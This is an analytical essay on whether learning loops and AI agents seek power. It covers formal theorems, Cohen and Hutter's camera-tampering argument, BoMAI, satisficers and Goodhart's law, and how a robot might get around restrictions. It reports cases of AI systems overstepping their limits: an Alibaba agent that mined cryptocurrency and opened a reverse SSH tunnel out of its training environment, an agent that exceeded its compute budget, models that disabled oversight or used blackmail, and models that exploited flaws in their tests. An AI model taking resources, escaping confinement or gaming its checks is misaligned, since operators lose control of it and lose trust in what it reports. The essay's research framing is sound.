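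Power here means the reward an agent can expect if it acts optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions and excluding the reward for its current state. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The junction has a power of 3/4, because the robot can choose the highest of three rewards.

Pac-Man is a larger example. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends in a single state that never changes, whereas a living Pac-Man can still reach thousands of other states. Dying immediately is therefore a mistake under most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

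How far ahead the robot plans makes a large difference. If only the next state's reward counts, the rooms beyond the junction don't matter. The robot then compares being off with standing at the junction, and if the junction has its own reward, each is better in half the arrangements. Many learning loops score candidates on short tests, and the theorem gives much less reason to expect such a loop to favour keeping options open for its own sake.

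The theorem is also about options, whereas premise 4 is about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power takes power away from others. They also give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Keeping options open can also favour restraint. In a room with a vase, most goals give a robot reason not to break the vase straight away, because the robot can't undo the damage later.

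The share of reward functions that favour walking on can also differ from the probability that a trained robot walks on. Suppose training makes each of the six arrangements that favour switching off 100 times as likely as each of the other 18. The robot then switches itself off with probability 600/618, or about 97%, although three-quarters of the arrangements favour walking on. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards, which makes some reward functions likelier than others. They think it may still be hard to find ones that don't reward seeking power in harmful ways.

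The operators of a learning loop wrote its target, so they don't have to rely on the count, which treats the target as a random draw from all possible targets. They can often check directly whether more computing power or money would raise this particular score, and whether any candidate could obtain them. Ignorance about goals matters more for what the loop produces, because its goals may differ from the target.

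### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI catastrophe requires showing that agents with many different goals would pursue power even if this meant permanently disempowering humanity. Its supporters usually defend the much weaker claim that power would help with many goals, which is easier to show. An agent may not pursue power that would be useful to it, because it may have other goals that count against doing so. For example, money would help Thorstad with a lot of things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

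In the bit universe, this dispute is about how low *w* is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent takes resources from the second region if *w* is low enough, and Thorstad asks why we should expect it to be that low. A small error in an agent's values need not lower *w* that far. For example, an agent that wants people to drink green tea slightly more than it should is misaligned but harmless.

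Thorstad accepts that training often produces unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to collect keys for their own sake. But he thinks that simple systems are prone to such mistakes and that a model trained on most of human knowledge is not. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it refused and gave moral reasons.

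That answer is evidence that the model understood what people want. It is weaker evidence about what a learning loop would produce, because the loop selects for behaviour that scores well. Understanding people's wishes changes the outcome only if acting on them scores at least as well as ignoring them. The reasoning models described earlier had also learned from a great deal of human writing, and they still exploited flaws in their tests.

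Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are much more pessimistic about fixed targets. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they argue that a capable enough agent tends to cause a catastrophe when it pursues a fixed objective that depends on what happens in the world, and they set out formal conditions for this. They agree that most known cases of AI systems gaming their objectives have been harmless, and that people can usually correct the objective afterwards. But human preferences are too complex to write down, so any fixed objective leaves something out, and whatever it leaves out has a *w* of zero. Thorstad's point about understanding would help only if the agent acted on that understanding rather than on the written objective.

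Thorstad also has objections to the counting theorem itself. One is that a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't explain why an agent would want to disempower humanity. The theorem supports a later step in the argument, that an agent already trying to disempower humanity would be harder to stop.

Another objection replaces the switched-off state in the robot example with Dreamland, a group of five connected states that the robot can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Five of the eight places the robot can end up are now in Dreamland. By the same counting, most goals favour going there, so the operators could make the robot harmless by telling it about Dreamland, which seems absurd. The natural reply is that a sensible robot wouldn't care which sheep-counting state it was in, so the five states should count as one. But then the number of states isn't what matters, and it is also unclear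 whether the three rooms should count separately. The count means little without an explanation of which differences between states an agent is likely to care about.

The last objection is that an agent with rearranged goals is a different agent. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts describes someone who enjoys robbing old ladies, but doesn't make it likely that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of bad options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

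This is a good objection to reading "most reward functions" as "most agents we might build", but it leaves open whether training is reliable enough, since it could make harmful goals rare but still too common. In the example with the weighted arrangements, the robot still avoids being switched off about 3% of the time, which would be alarming if even one failure couldn't be undone. Thorstad's comparison with people is also less reassuring for systems that a loop has selected mainly for their scores, because parents don't usually raise children that way.

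The philosopher Dmitri Gallow takes a middle position. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may be biased towards keeping their options open, even if nobody knows what they want. Such a bias doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its options open, much less that it will try to make every option as secure as possible. Gallow adds that disempowering people could close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. The bias could therefore give an agent a reason not to disempower people.

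### When more power helps with any goal

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how far it is true that power is useful for almost any goal. The paper assumes an agent that maximises its expected score over a set of final outcomes, and defines power by the range of probabilities the agent can give those outcomes. If one position lets the agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. But the agent may gain nothing from that choice, because it might not want the extra options.

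A more general kind of power is useful for any goal. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With a small budget, an agent can give any one outcome it chooses a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. With a larger budget, it can raise that chance to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others is better off with the larger budget.

If the agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the small budget is worth 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the large one is worth 0.7. If a failed attempt to get the large budget always leads to the worst outcome, the agent should try as long as the chance of failure is below about 11%. Gallow has objected that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results are still informative, because they imply that an agent may be willing to give something up or run a risk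 for power.

The prediction becomes stronger as the agent stands to gain more power. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. The agent with the small budget would accept a 37% chance of disaster to get it, and almost as high a chance for near-absolute power. But if the agent could already get its favourite outcome with a probability of 95%, leaving 2.5% for each of the others, it would accept less than a 4% chance of disaster, because it already expects to do well without a fight.

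Many choices can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one to 50%, leaving the other three at one in six each. An agent that likes all but one outcome wants the first power, which guarantees it a good result. An agent that likes only one outcome wants the second, which gives it a one in two chance of success instead of one in three. We can't say which power is greater without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose.

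He concludes that the thesis would be most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It would be much less useful for predicting agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and have to give up a lot to try to get more. The usual argument for premise 4 is therefore strongest when something like premise 6 is already true and an agent could win the contest for resources if it tried. It gives less support to the idea that a weak system will start taking resources and become strong that way.

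An agent can also gain power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all agree to whatever toppings any of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Premise 5 requires that kind of conflict over resources such as energy, and whether it arises depends on what the loop would do with the resources as well as on how much there is.

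### A loop that protects a perfect score

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason to think that a system could still have a use for more resources after reaching its maximum score. The argument concerns an agent that learns what its goal is from the rewards it receives and plans far ahead. Cohen and Hutter explain it with a thought experiment in an article for The Conversation.

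A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. People want the agent to improve the world and so raise the number. But the number on the box and the number the camera sees have always been the same, so the agent cannot tell from experience which of them is its reward.

The agent can use a piece of paper to test whether its reward depends on the number the box shows or the number the camera sees. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent holds a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It receives a reward of 1. If reward followed the box, it would have been 0.4, so the agent rejects that idea. Any such experiment would give the same result, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

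A sheet of paper is enough to produce a perfect score today. But the agent wants to see a 1 for as long as possible, and the paper might fall down, or an asteroid, a cosmic ray or an annoyed human might damage the camera. Suppose it wants the camera to last 1,000 years. Its chances depend on the risk of losing the camera in any one year:

| Risk in each year | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|
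| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 90.5% |
| 0.001% | 99.0% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% |

Even while the camera sees a 1, the agent can use more energy to raise the chance that it will keep seeing a 1. It could build thicker walls, make spare parts or develop a way to deflect asteroids, but the chance would never reach 100%. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, this would leave no energy for things like growing food.

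The argument undermines the choice that premise 2 seems to offer, because a loop can stop improving, in the sense that its score no longer rises, and still compete with its operators. An agent that maximises reward has no threshold below which it ignores a gain, so it would still act to raise the chance of survival from 99.0% to 99.9%, a difference many people would call negligible. Saturation is therefore safe only if the system also stops acting to influence what happens next.

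The five-line loop stops at its maximum score, and its code includes no long-term planning. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's conclusion applies to an agent that plans to secure future rewards. A loop might produce such an agent but need not be one itself. Many AI models also receive no reward after training, so they have no reward signal to protect unless training has given them a similar goal.

In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the conclusion that such an agent would kill everyone. The agent must be able to think of both explanations of its reward and see the value of testing them. It must have no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended, and it must lose little by running the test. Lasting control over its reward must be possible, and a sufficiently advanced agent must be able to beat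 the people who try to stop it. Cohen assigns a probability to each assumption and puts the overall chance of such a catastrophe above 35%. For comparison, if each of six assumptions had an 84% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 35% chance that all six were true.

Critics mostly doubt that trained systems pursue reward, since training may leave them with habits, or with a goal that only resembles reward. A defender can answer that it doesn't matter why the agent pursues reward. An agent that treats reward as evidence of success, and keeps refining its idea of success to fit that evidence, will face the same ambiguity between the box and the camera. This reply applies only to agents that keep learning what to aim for. An agent that settled on its goal early, and afterwards learns only how to achieve it, might see that it could fool the camera but have no interest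 in doing so.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the agent can beat people, which is close to premise 6 itself. If an agent's camera already has a 99.0% chance of lasting, starting a conflict to reach 99.9% would lower its overall chance if the conflict carried even a 1% risk of destroying the camera. A weak agent with a perfect score therefore has good reason to leave people alone. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne explain why an agent strong enough to win would still seek more energy, but not how a learning loop would make it that strong.

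### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The mining by Alibaba's coding agent ROME, mentioned earlier, is a real case of an agent taking resources during training. *Let It Flow* reports that the researchers first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. But the firewall alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, in several training runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They also found from the logs that the agent itself had started the actions that caused the traffic.

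The agent had used some of the graphics processors supplied for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and it had also set up a reverse SSH tunnel. Its tasks required neither. A reverse SSH tunnel is an outgoing connection through which an outside computer can send commands back in, so it can get around a firewall that blocks incoming connections.

In one respect, this case is stronger than premise 4 requires. The agent used the processors for a purpose its operators had not intended, while opening a route out of the place where they had tried to confine it. There was no sign of this in the training scores. A training loop can therefore produce an agent that goes beyond what its operators granted, even if nobody asks it to or writes that behavior into the target.

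In another respect, the case is an awkward fit for premise 4. Under that premise, a loop takes resources because they help it improve, but the mining took computing power away from training. The researchers call these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but they don't identify a goal that the mining served or report that the agent spent any proceeds on its tasks. The theorems described above predict that an agent will take resources it can use, which doesn't explain why it would waste the ones it has.

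The mining could have other explanations. The model's training data, a vast amount of internet text and code, will have included examples of people using spare processors for mining, and the model might have imitated them when it found some. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a useless action that happens to accompany a successful one, if the useless action doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The researchers don't report how many times the mining occurred or whether it became more common as training went on. One such case proves that resource-taking can happen, but not how often it happens or whether the pressure to score well caused it.

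Afterwards, the researchers built test tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of safe behaviour for later training. That may prevent a repeat, but it won't show what caused the mining. The RSIGym agent described earlier, which made model calls outside its compute budget, is in one way closer to what premise 4 predicts, because extra calls could have helped with its task. A better test would train copies of one agent on two sets of tasks. Both sets would offer the same opportunities to take computing power, but taking more would raise the score in only one. If resource-taking grew during training only on that set, the target would be the likely cause.

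## Targets and designs for which more resources stop helping

The loop that guesses the decimals of pi is a counterexample to the claim that every learning loop with enough resources will compete with its operators, but it does no valuable work. The more important question is whether a loop that does valuable work can run out of uses for resources.

### Tasks that end

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once, and they finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution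 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Once the proof had passed the checker, another 10,000 agents could not have improved the result. A learning loop can stop at that point if its second line is "while resources remain and the score is below the maximum". That line is outside `current`, so the loop can't edit it.

However, a reachable target limits the use for resources only after it is reached. Until the proof arrived, extra agents were very useful. OpenAI had also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one on fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result to build on.

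Some targets also look reachable when they are not. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. A group trying to prove something false will never finish, so it needs a time limit as well as a target. In this case people decided where the agents should work and could choose new problems afterwards. The model behind the agents was still in training and improving when OpenAI published the proof.

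### The last fraction of a per cent

An agent that maximises its probability of success may never treat a task as finished. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It keeps recounting them, because there is always some chance that it has miscounted.

Suppose an agent thinks its proof has only a 99.9% chance of being correct, because the checker might have a bug. Building a second checker that catches nine out of ten of the remaining errors, and repairing whatever it finds, would raise that chance to 99.99%. A third checker like it would raise the chance to 99.999%. If only the chance of success counts, each checker is worth building, even if it needs its own power station. The earlier argument about an agent that protects its camera works the same way.

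The gains shrink quickly, however, so even a small deduction for each checker can stop the process. The second checker adds 0.09 percentage points and the third adds only 0.009. If the target deducts 0.01 points for every checker, the agent builds the second and stops. The objection therefore applies to targets that deduct nothing for resources. Designers can still easily leave out a deduction that matters. For example, a deduction for the electricity bill would not discourage an agent from using stolen electricity.

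A deadline also helps. If the task is to have a correct proof by midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can change whether it succeeded, though it could still acquire a lot of resources before then. *Superintelligence 12*, from the same series of online discussions as *Superintelligence 16*, lists finding better ways to specify limited goals as a subject for further research.

Current models rarely behave like the AI in Bostrom's example that keeps recounting its paperclips. Young points out in *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* (2026) that they accept a good enough result and don't seem to reason about removing the last doubts. One reply is that this is because their abilities are limited (for example, they tend to get worse over long tasks), and that more capable models with the same values would maximise. Either the models' values or their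 limited abilities could explain what they do now. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving successive models an easy task and a huge budget, and measuring how much of the budget each model uses for rechecking.

### Settling for good enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. If its threshold is an expected nine paperclips, it is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has made ten. This design may be less safe than it sounds. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser always does at least as well on average and becoming one may be simpler than working out a complicated plan.

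One of Armstrong's readers gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine, so she can expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

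Whether Sally has a reason to rewrite herself depends on how we define a satisficer. She would have none if she could commit in advance to refusing the first offer. She would also have none if her score counted every number above nine as nine, because both strategies would then be worth 8.5. But an agent that maximises a capped score can still gain by becoming more certain that it has reached the cap, so it may keep checking.

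Armstrong's argument shows that becoming a maximiser can be good enough for a satisficer, but other choices usually are too. The definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one it will pick. It might make nine paperclips by hand, or build a machine that makes them without end. If its threshold is on the expected number of paperclips, it might even accept a one in a billion chance of making ten billion, because the expected number is then ten.

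Choosing at random among the acceptable options doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the robot in the hallway, which can switch itself off or enter one of three rooms, accepts any outcome worth at least 3 out of 4. Being off is acceptable in half of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, and the robot then chooses it half the time. So it switches itself off in a quarter of cases, as often as a maximiser would. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a general version of this result for many ways of making decisions. Like the earlier theorems, it only counts possible goals.

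A better rule limits which options the agent picks from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilisation, in which the agent takes a trusted source of actions, such as things people might do, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction *f*. If actions from the trusted source cause an average harm of *c*, the selected actions cause an average harm of at most *c*/*f*. For example, suppose one action in 10,000 would be disastrous. If the agent picks from the top 1%, the chance of disaster is at most 1%, even if all the disastrous actions score well.

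More computing power can't raise that limit, since it only makes the ranking more accurate. But the limit applies to a single choice, so the risk grows with repeated choices. After 100 independent choices with a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The operators can reduce the risk by picking from a larger fraction, but the chosen actions will then score lower.

### A sealed room and a short horizon

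An agent may also have no use for outside resources because it cares only about rewards it will receive soon. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. In each exchange, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts up to a fixed number of exchanges. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining exchanges earn 0. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode.

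Suppose an episode has 60 exchanges, and BoMAI could use ten of them to persuade the operator to help it take over the world's computers. It might lose reward on those ten, and the takeover could begin only after the operator had left the room, when all the episode's rewards were already fixed. So the plan would earn no more reward than doing the task, and probably less, however clever BoMAI is.

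BoMAI has to learn how the world works, so in some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses its actions. BoMAI asks for the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the episode, and the probability that it asks falls towards zero over time.

"Unambitious" means that the agent does not seek arbitrary power in the outside world, and "asymptotically" means that this is true after enough episodes. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They also proved that there is very probably an episode after which BoMAI is always unambitious, and that its designers can bring this probability as close to 100% as they like by changing one setting. The proof doesn't show how many episodes this takes.

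The first result assumes that a correct description of the world is among the hypotheses BoMAI considers from the start. This makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

The safety result also needs an assumption about memory. The computer stores each reward after the operator types it, so BoMAI might come to treat the stored number as its real reward. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into getting someone to change that number later. As with the magic box and the camera, experience alone can't rule out this view of the reward if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

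To prevent this, the designers multiply a hypothesis's starting probability by a number *β* between 0 and 1 for every unit of memory it needs to predict events within an episode. If *β* is 0.1, a hypothesis that needs ten extra units starts out ten billion times less likely. The proof assumes that any accurate hypothesis in which BoMAI can raise its reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true hypothesis does, because it has to keep track of the outside world during the episode. This assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it is slight. Cohen and colleagues found that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better programs on a public leaderboard for learning agents.

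They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer and that no information leaks from the room. If all these assumptions hold, BoMAI is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent reward-maximiser seeks power. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), reports no other general algorithm with such a proof. There is only an informal argument for the time before the guarantee takes effect. BoMAI should learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

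BoMAI's answers can still do harm after the operator carries them out of the room. BoMAI gains nothing by making an answer either harmful or harmless, and a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the previous answer. That works only if the operators haven't already acted on the previous answer in a way they can't undo.

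Training a neural network on one-hour tasks would not necessarily produce an agent like BoMAI, which calculates its actions from a target that covers one episode. The network might acquire goals that extend beyond the hour, because a trained network's goals can differ from the target used to train it.

### Copying people

An imitation learner predicts what a person would do, and then does it. Its score is highest when nobody can tell its behaviour from a person's, and after that more computing power can't raise the score. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitation learner would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who had such control would let humanity die out. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation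 of anybody, and its training would push it away from such behaviour.

They answer six objections. One, based on a remark Yudkowsky made in 2023, is that a system must contain a planner to imitate people who make plans. This planner might discover that the best way to reach its goal is to take control of humanity, and then do so.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the system needs to reproduce human planning, which is often quite good but a bit lazy, and doesn't use every available resource. They also point out that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. Suppose the planner works out how to get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. Its output is a list of keystrokes, which the rest of the system uses to predict what a person would type, so no emails have been sent. If the operators connect the system to an email account, it will send what it predicts a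 person would send.

This is a good reply to the objection, but it is less reassuring about smaller harms. People steal computing power, and a faithful imitator of people in general would sometimes do the same. The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency may have learned to do so from human examples. The argument is also about individuals, and a million copies of an imitator, each working ten times as fast as a person, might together do things no person has ever been able to do.

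Developers train most current language models with rewards as well as by imitation. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes models that disable oversight or resort to blackmail to achieve a goal, and calls this "implicit agency", meaning agent-like behaviour that nobody designed. These cases show that a system that began by imitating people can later behave very differently from most of them, but they don't show what would happen if training stopped at imitation.

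### Any goal, pursued to the extreme

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a fault in a test and gets a higher score than any honest candidate could. A loop that tries 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of finding one of these, and a loop that tries 10,000 has a chance of over 99.99%. The extra computing power raises the score but makes the result worse for the operators.

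El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of optimizing a measure depends critically on how often it differs greatly from the real goal. If very large gaps are common enough, optimizing the measure further can become useless or even harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that training does not reliably produce a system that pursues its training objective, so even a perfect target would not be enough.

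In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider a far more drastic version, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which holds that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme", would wipe out humanity. They take no position on whether it is true. The law concerns only the limit of extremely powerful optimisation, and doesn't predict how much optimisation would be fatal or whether anybody could achieve that much.

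The Navier–Stokes search doesn't refute this law, because "virtually any" allows exceptions and a search that stops when a checker accepts the proof has not pursued its goal to the extreme. An agent that kept building checkers forever would be closer to the case the law covers. Human feedback doesn't automatically create an exception, because if people keep correcting an AI's goal, the whole process may amount to maximising their approval over the long term.

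Kovarik and colleagues set out a typical argument for the law in four steps, and work out what a formal model must contain before it can test each one:

| Step in the argument | What the model must contain | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as happiness and harm that are not basic parts of the model | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
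| An imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its environment | Almost everything can be altered or taken apart | A virtual conference site full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A racing game in which a boat can crash |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough agent | At least one of the four ways around restrictions described below | A model of the Earth built inside Minecraft |

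They illustrate the last step with a powerful robot that must stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or use some effect its designers didn't know about. A model should therefore include other agents that respond flexibly, a way for the agent to copy itself, restrictions that are objects in the environment, or dynamics the designer doesn't know about.

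The people who build the model must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. Finally, experts must be able to find near-optimal strategies in it and prove they are near-optimal, or the model can't support a rigorous theoretical argument. The real world meets every condition except the last one.

Simple models are solvable because they leave these things out. The hallway contains no people and nothing the robot could take apart. The universe of bits described earlier lets an agent burn everything, but it reduces what people want to a pattern of 0s and 1s. BoMAI's proof covers a very broad set of possible worlds, but it assumes the room and the computer stay intact, so it doesn't establish whether an extremely powerful agent would find a way around them.

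Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a model with all the necessary features may be too complex to analyse. Experiments could replace theory, but they might require building the dangerous systems. So if the law is true, scientists might be unable to show this in advance with existing methods. Kovarik and colleagues think it may still be possible to split the problem into parts that simpler models can handle.

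### Rivals with open-ended systems

A developer that limits its own system gains little protection if a rival builds one that can take resources from everybody. Whether limited designs stay in use depends partly on how much their users give up, which can be very little for tasks with a definite end. The Navier–Stokes search had a reachable target and produced one of the most famous results in mathematics. OpenAI began it after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems. Competition therefore led OpenAI to start a large search, but didn't require it to build a system with an endless goal.

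The disadvantage is greater for tasks with no natural end. One of the replies to Young gives the example of maximising user engagement, where more is always better. A system that ignores everything after the current hour is also poorly suited to running a factory for ten years, unless people divide the work into short tasks. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect pure imitation to produce abilities beyond those of the people it copies. Developers who want systems that do science better than any living person will be tempted to add rewards.

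*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes a possible compromise, a cautious agent that consults a human mentor less and less often and eventually does at least about as well as the mentor. The paper gives an informal argument and a toy example, but no general proof, that the agent would greatly outperform some mentors.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from If Anyone Builds It, doubts that a mind could match humanity's largest achievements without tenacity. But people can supply some of that tenacity by setting an AI one limited task after another, as OpenAI's staff did when they moved agents between problems and passed useful ideas from one group to the next. This takes time and attention, so a company could save money by handing the job to an AI with a broader goal. Another reply to Young predicts that people will ask capable AIs to take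 open-ended actions that make life much better.

Cohen and Hutter think governments will have to restrict long-term planning agents and should not delay doing so by heavily restricting safer designs at the same time. Voluntary restraint becomes less reliable as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each had a 5% chance per year of switching to an open-ended planner, the chance that none would switch within five years would be about 8%.

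## Whether the loop needs a model of itself

According to premise 7, a loop can improve itself, take resources and outcompete its operators without a self-model. People discussing this claim often confuse self-models with world models, self-awareness or consciousness.

A weather forecasting program has a world model, because it predicts what the air will do, but it has no self-model. It can forecast a flood in the building where it runs without representing that its own computer will fail. With a map of the city's computers, it could predict which ones will fail, but it would have a self-model only if it also identified one of them as the computer running its own calculations. Self-models can be very limited. A robot vacuum cleaner tracks its own position in a flat, but it usually doesn't represent itself as something that people could copy or throw away.

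In debates about AI, self-awareness usually means a system's knowledge that it exists and can affect the world, which is close to a self-model. Introspection means knowledge of its own workings, such as how it reached an answer. Consciousness means subjective experience, and a system might have a detailed self-model without it. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) define introspection by what a system can compute about itself. They treat a language model's remarks about its feelings as patterns learned from text, not as evidence that it has feelings.

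Current language models have partial self-models. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite an experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to make the same predictions. But in another experiment, models were no better at working out their own settings than another model's. Any well-informed observer could therefore infer some of what looks like self-knowledge.

### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

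Steven Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) proposed building an AI without a model of itself. Developers would train a system to predict missing pieces of internet data, but prevent it from recording anything about its own computation. It might learn from the news that an AI project uses a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but it would never conclude that it was that project. To find a cure for cancer, the operators would ask for the most likely story in which somebody discovers one within ten years. If a scientist in the story combined two therapies, the operators would try that combination.

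Byrnes argued that a system that does not know it is a physical computation could not plan to deceive people or protect itself. It could still help its operators improve it if they described it in the third person and asked how scientists might make such a machine better.

Byrnes presented the self-unaware oracle as brainstorming, and one reader doubted that anybody knew how to build one. A system that predicts the world often does better if it knows that it affects the world. For example, once newspapers report that the oracle has found a cure, good predictions about medical research have to take the oracle into account. Byrnes suggested asking only for cures that people discover without access to any AI oracle. The reader accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but expected ordinary training to produce self-models anyway.

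In the same discussion, Byrnes distinguished two kinds of optimisation. In Level-1 optimisation, a system first takes a useful action by chance and then tends to repeat it, as in a population of evolving bacteria. In Level-2 optimisation, the system takes useful actions more often than chance from the start because it predicts their results, as people do. Byrnes accepted that any program might do Level-1 optimisation through its physical effects, but thought that only Level-2 optimisation was unusually dangerous. To do Level-2 optimisation in the real world, a program would need a world model and knowledge of how its own operations affect the world.

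The five-line loop does only Level-1 optimisation. If Byrnes is right, premise 7 is false and the loop becomes unusually dangerous only by producing something with a self-model.

### A program that writes zeros

A commenter replied with a story about a program that knows only how to read and write memory, and tries only to fill it with zeros. After filling its own memory, it finds a security gap by chance and starts writing zeros in other programs' memory. Then, also by chance, it discovers the network connection and finds requests that bring back more zeros, which overloads other computers. Eventually it disrupts all electronic communication and produces enough radiation to kill everything on Earth. The commenter admitted that this would take a lot of luck, but warned against underestimating how lucky a powerful optimiser can be.

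The steps need very different amounts of luck, because the score encourages some of them and not others:

| Step | What it requires | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fill its own memory | Ordinary write commands | Rises with every zero |
| Enter other programs' memory | An exact sequence of commands that exploits a fault | Stays flat until the whole sequence works |
| Get zeros from the network | Valid requests to other computers | Rises only if incoming zeros count |
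| Overload the internet | A huge number of requests | Falls when the other computers stop answering |
| Produce deadly radiation | Powerful equipment that ordinary computers don't control | Falls if the computers or their power supply fail |

Suppose the security gap opens only for one exact sequence of 5 bytes. At a billion random tries a second, the program would find it in about 18 minutes on average. If the sequence were 20 bytes, the search would take more than 10³¹ years. Mistakes can also end the search. An operating system normally shuts down a program that tries to write outside its own memory, and a program that did get out could easily overwrite the operating system and crash the computer.

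The network step has another problem. Incoming zeros don't raise the program's score if they overwrite memory that was already full of zeros. They would raise it only if the score counted every zero that arrives, which is a different goal from the one the program started with.

The commenter pointed to evolution as a similarly simple process that has produced very complex results without a self-model. Evolution depends less on luck than the story does, because it can keep and build on each success, as the five-line loop did when its score counted correct bits.

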